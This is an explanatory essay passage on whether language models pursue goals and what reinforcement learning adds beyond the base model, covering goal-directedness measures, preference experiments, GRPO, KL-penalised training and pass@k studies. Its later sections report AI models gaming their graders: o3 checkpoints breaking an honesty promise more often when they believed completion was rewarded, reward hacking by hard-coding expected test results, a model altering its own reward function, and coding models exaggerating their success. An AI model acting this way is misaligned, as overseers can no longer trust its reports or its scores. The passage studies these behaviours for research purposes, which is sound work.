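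They also prove that MEG is zero for any variable a system can't affect, so a base model under teacher forcing has no goal-directedness toward the text it reads. Its predictions do affect its loss, so accurate prediction could still be a goal during pretraining. In a rollout, the model determines the text, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on its own text would not be very insightful, because with a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. A useful test would measure a variable further from the model's actions, like the room temperature in the heater example. A system can still score low if the test leaves out the variable it was pursuing.

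### Experiments on effort and preferences

Most experiments on goals in language models use post-trained models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models make full use of their abilities when someone gives them a goal. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R* is the score the model would get by fully using the abilities it showed on separate subtasks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers averaged 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.75.

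Most of the eight chat models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about each model. But Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that appeared in the prompt. They also point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which would discourage repeated measurement. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

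In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied preferences that didn't come from the prompt. They asked seven instruction-tuned models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. The scales correctly predicted 94% of further choices, so the preferences were coherent.

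Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome was near the top of the model's scale in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in another. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman used similar comparisons to test other changes to the prompt.

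| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since the appeal for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The harmful outcomes also made the writing worse, so the models took account of what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model will work toward the outcomes it chooses.

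How well a model's stated preferences match its behaviour may depend on the kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to models' answers with their choices in the last round of games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. The fitted preferences only partly predicted the outcomes, and the most consistent mismatch concerned the model's own monetary payoff.

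Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found closer agreement between stated preferences and behaviour when models chose what to do instead of how well to do it. They let three post-trained Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room's letters were about topics the model had said it liked, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some of the 90 sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably overall, but the strength of the correlation varied by model and condition. This agreement doesn't show whether the preferences belong to the network or only to the Assistant character, because the Assistant both stated the preferences and chose the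 rooms.

These experiments with mazes, blocks, competitions and rooms all used post-trained models, so they provide little evidence about base models. Any goal found in them could have come from post-training, and if none was found, the base model could still have had one that post-training removed.

Repeating the competition with a base model would not settle the matter either. People often write more carefully when something they value is at stake, so a base model that predicts people well might write better after a prompt with higher stakes, regardless of any preferences the network has. The effect of "world-class" fits this explanation, since the phrase is evidence about who is writing.

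To find a goal that belongs to the network as a whole, researchers need to vary the outcome while keeping the evidence about the author the same. The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues comes close, but it used tasks that the post-trained model liked or disliked. The base model showed no clear preference. A broader version could test thousands of outcomes, swapping which one goes with heads to cancel any general tendency to write "heads". Researchers can read the probabilities from the network, so they could detect even a consistent preference of one percentage point.

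## What reward-based training adds

A base model and the reward-trained model developers make from it share an architecture and most of their knowledge, so comparing them can show what reward contributes. Few comparisons isolate reward completely, because the *starting model*, the model that reinforcement learning begins with, has usually already had other post-training.

### The first policy

Reinforcement learning begins with a copy of the existing weights, so the starting model is also the first policy. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), trains it on a mathematics problem as follows:

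1. The current model writes several complete answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the above-average answers and lowers the probability of every token in the rest, in proportion to these differences.

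The updated model writes the next group of answers. Unlike in pretraining, the model trains on its own answers, and the algorithm scores each one as a whole.

If all eight answers are wrong, none is above average and the weights don't change. The algorithm therefore can't reinforce a behaviour that the initial policy never produces. Frans and colleagues showed this with a coding model that they rewarded for seven communication habits. Three of the habits never appeared in a model trained on the coding reward alone, and they were still at 0% after 200 steps of GRPO with a reward for each. Another habit rose from 4% to 48%. Adding a training signal based on written feedback raised the three missing habits to 85%, 55% and 64%.

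The first policy also affects whether a model learns to reason before it answers. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study an agent on a row of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent always walks left in one internal state and always walks right in the other. It can use a turn to switch states, which is a simple form of thinking because it changes nothing outside the agent. Each turn of delay reduces the value of the reward by a tenth.

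An agent that begins in the left-walking state first learns to switch states and then walk right. After ten rounds of improvement, it walks right immediately, without switching. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy involves no thinking in this sense, and that an agent learns to choose a thought only if its policy already does better in the state the thought leads to. On this account, a language model that learns to reason at length for reward is learning to reach useful behaviour that its initial policy already contained.

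### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

Maximising reward alone would eventually put all the probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this *distribution collapse* in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because the objective doesn't reward variety. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model.

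Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model writes the text x, π(x) the probability under the new policy, and r(x) the reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new policy from the base model. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of each unit of divergence. To find the best policy, define

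π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts β times the divergence of π from π*, which reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the base probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

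Suppose a base model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. At β = 1, the second answer's new probability is 0.2e / (0.8 + 0.2e), or about 40%.

| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | Penalty at β = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (base model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 40% (optimum) | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
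| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 |

With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the second answer's probability at the optimum is 99.98%.

### Reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. In the example, the prior odds of the second answer are 1 to 4. The reward multiplies these odds by e (about 2.7) at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalised reinforcement learning approximates a Bayesian update of the base model, conditioned on its texts scoring well.

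A program could get the same distribution from the base model without training. It would sample an answer, keeping the second answer whenever it came up and the first with probability exp(−1/β). After each rejection, it would sample again. At β = 1, the program keeps the first answer 37% of the times it comes up, and the second again makes up about 40% of the results.

This favours the simulator account. Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.8 to the text being by a careless author, who would always give the first answer, and 0.2 to its being by a careful author, who would always give the second. Reward then changes these probabilities, much as a prompt naming a careful professor would. If the desire to be right belonged to the careful author before training, the formula doesn't imply that the network itself has acquired that desire. The persona account of the Assistant describes post-training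 in a similar way.

Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that training on reward without the penalty makes the text degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without using reinforcement learning work about as well as the penalised version. They infer that the penalised version succeeds because of the penalty.

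However, their result describes the optimum, and training may end far from it. If training stops early, the final policy depends on the path the algorithm took as well as on the prior and the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats early stopping as an implicit penalty, and reports that explicit penalties often make little difference by comparison. But it describes as doubtful whether the exact Bayesian result still holds for implicit penalties.

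With only two answers, early stopping looks the same as a penalty, because any probability between 20% and 100% is the optimum for some β. The two can differ when there are three answers. Suppose two are correct, with base probabilities of 15% and 5%. They have the same reward, so a Bayesian update keeps their odds at 3 to 1. Ordinary policy-gradient training samples the more common answer more often and reinforces it more, so the odds tend to grow.

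A Bayesian could still call training with a weak penalty an update, but the base model would have almost no influence except on choices between texts with nearly equal rewards. For example, Anthropic's early work on learning from human feedback used β = 0.001, at which one extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

The derivation also assumes that the model writes the whole text. Suppose instead that a model chooses between a safe action that always earns 0.6 and a gamble that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The base model chooses each half the time, and β is 0.1. A Bayesian update on both the action and its result raises the probability of the gamble to 96%, because it also raises the probability of winning. Reinforcement learning can't change the odds of the gamble, so it compares the average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and chooses the safe action 73% of the time. When tools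 or users supply part of the text, training on reward can therefore teach a model about the consequences of its actions in a way that conditioning on a good outcome does not.

### Finding answers the base model could already give

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities by giving the starting model and the reward-trained model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the starting model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that starting models caught up with reward-trained ones and overtook them when given hundreds of attempts.

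In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base. They did no supervised fine-tuning first, which makes the before-and-after comparison unusually clean. They tested the base and trained models on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also built a hybrid that used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones, and otherwise sampled from the base model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once.

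| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

Training nearly doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but the advantage disappeared by 256 attempts. Some of the base model's successes after many attempts may be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

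The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet in the main experiment it recovered 90.5% of the improvement on a single attempt. The effect is large because each borrowed token changes the text the base model continues from. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the improvement. Using a fixed rule to make the base model write "Wait", as the trained model does, lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model must therefore have learned something about when to write it.

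Zhang and colleagues also sampled the base model's answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which made the most probable answers even more probable. This helped on an easier test but did not consistently improve results on AIME. Reward-based training had raised the probability of successful answers, which were not always the ones the base model was already most likely to give.

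Two studies of other abilities found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing its most probable token, answered correctly only after training. Before training, the model could already solve each problem at least once in 64 sampled attempts. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting, and finds modest improvements in reasoning after longer training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made facts stored in a model easier to recall, though the trained model's advantage was smaller when both models had 256 attempts.

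Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the other model finished eight attempts, all wrong. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing before the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a reward-trained model had solved, 3.5% were confirmed when Yang resampled or read the answers.

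These results suggest that the base model can do more than its usual behaviour shows, but the two models are still different policies. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts will usually fail at it, and a user who gets only one answer can't know whether it came from the successful attempt.

### Tasks that take several steps

Results from tool use give more support to the idea that reward creates new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions. One copy imitated expert search records, and the other learned by GRPO from its own searches. They then gave each version 64 attempts at 300 new problems, with up to five searches per attempt where a search tool was available. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once.

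| 100 problems of each type | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved five dependent-search problems it had not solved before and failed one it had. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. Also, a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the five before reinforcement learning.

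The contrast with imitation is stronger. Of the dependent-search problems that only one of the two copies solved, the reward-trained copy solved nine and the imitator solved one. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the learning signal, since the questions were the same. But the copies' training text also came from different writers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reward from the effect of who wrote the text.

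*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in a search agent trained from the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16. The starting model might still have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

Improvements on individual steps can add up to a new ability when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new composite skills this way, by improving steps the model could already handle. One could describe the same change as bringing out ten old abilities or creating one new one, so part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability.

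However, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that individual steps did not generally improve. They trained an already post-trained model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks that included writing programs and crossing a simulated frozen lake. They then placed the versions from before and after this training in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. A program scored the code by the tests it passed and calculated the exact value of each move on the lake.

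| Comparison | Programming | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a deliberate error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after an error, starting model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after an error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was slightly worse than the model it started from in ordinary situations but much better at recovering from mistakes. Its advantage on whole tasks shrank when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.10.

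One would expect this kind of change from rewarding only the final result. An early mistake doesn't reduce the reward if the model corrects it later, so the training favours recovery over caution. The change also matters for the goal definition, because a system that gets back on course after someone disturbs it is steering toward an outcome in a fuller sense than one that makes good moves only when nothing goes wrong. A base model that continues from an error as a careless author would has less of this ability. But Zhu and colleagues' starting model also recovered in some cases, so the difference is one of degree.

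### Whether training creates a goal of its own

A model that aims to complete the task and one that aims for a high score often act the same way, so better recovery doesn't show what a model is aiming for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by changing what a model believed about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its outputs. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI collaborated on the study.

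In one experiment, researchers made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the two copies should behave differently.

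They ran this test on checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without its safety training. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences tended to become more influential during training, while the relative influence of users and developers changed comparatively little.

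The growing gap is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to what it believed about grading. It doesn't show how the original base model would have behaved, because even the early checkpoint had already had some reward-based training. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

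Researchers disagree about how far such behaviour extends. The 2026 essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". According to the essay, models can adapt to beliefs about a grader, but much of their everyday misbehaviour is reflexive. For example, a coding model may keep exaggerating its success after a user has made clear that this is unwelcome, even though a model trying to please the user would stop.

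A researcher on the o3 study replied that the essay gave too much weight to personal experience and that evidence of adaptation was growing across models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two, describing current misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like an effort to perform well in training and evaluations.

### Reward and the word "agent"

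Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argues that calling a trained network an "agent" should not lead anyone to conclude that it plans or pursues goals. Researchers were calling trained policies "agents" by 1995, long before anyone could study what reward does to a large neural network. Turner compares this to a detective who calls a suspect "the criminal" before investigating. He prefers the word "policy" until someone has shown that a network does either.

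In a policy-gradient algorithm, reward is a number that determines how the weights change. If a robot receives reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. This can happen without the robot representing the reward at all, so training doesn't necessarily make it want reward.

One reply is that selecting for long-run results favours systems that pursue goals. Log loss compares every token with one correct continuation, while any successful route earns a reward given at the end of a task. Over many varied tasks, a network that keeps track of the desired result and adjusts its actions should succeed more often than one with fixed habits. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many environments, so they expect more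 training to strengthen it.

Turner answers that selection for a result doesn't guarantee a desire for that result, using the same comparison with evolution as Scott Alexander's essay. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever regularly accompanies reward. If the robot's bins are always red, its training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours tidying up. This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning must produce a system that wants reward. It is less effective against the weaker claim that such training encourages pursuing some goal, and the improvement in error recovery supports that claim.

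Turner has since revised part of the argument, accepting in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is, so training could strengthen thoughts about obtaining it. But most known cases of "reward hacking" involve unintended ways of completing a task, like writing the expected test results into a program, and few involve tampering with the reward itself. In an Anthropic experiment, a model that could alter its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the essay suggested that models like o3 do want to solve the task in some weak sense, because they try new tricks that training never rewarded.

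Turner argues that training a network with reward doesn't prove that it has goals. By the same reasoning, the absence of reward doesn't prove that a base model lacks them, and Turner warns that pretraining alone doesn't make a model safe. The selection argument gives a reason to expect less goal pursuit from a base model, since log loss never favoured a network for the effects of its outputs. But a base model can still write as authors who pursue goals, and its training data may include text about AI systems that seek reward.

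Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate what a model learned from text from what it learned from reward. The invented documents have the form of pretraining text, so a base model fine-tuned on them would still have had only next-token training. If it followed the grader's supposed preferences before receiving any reward, at least part of later checkpoints' tendency to do so would have come from the corpus.
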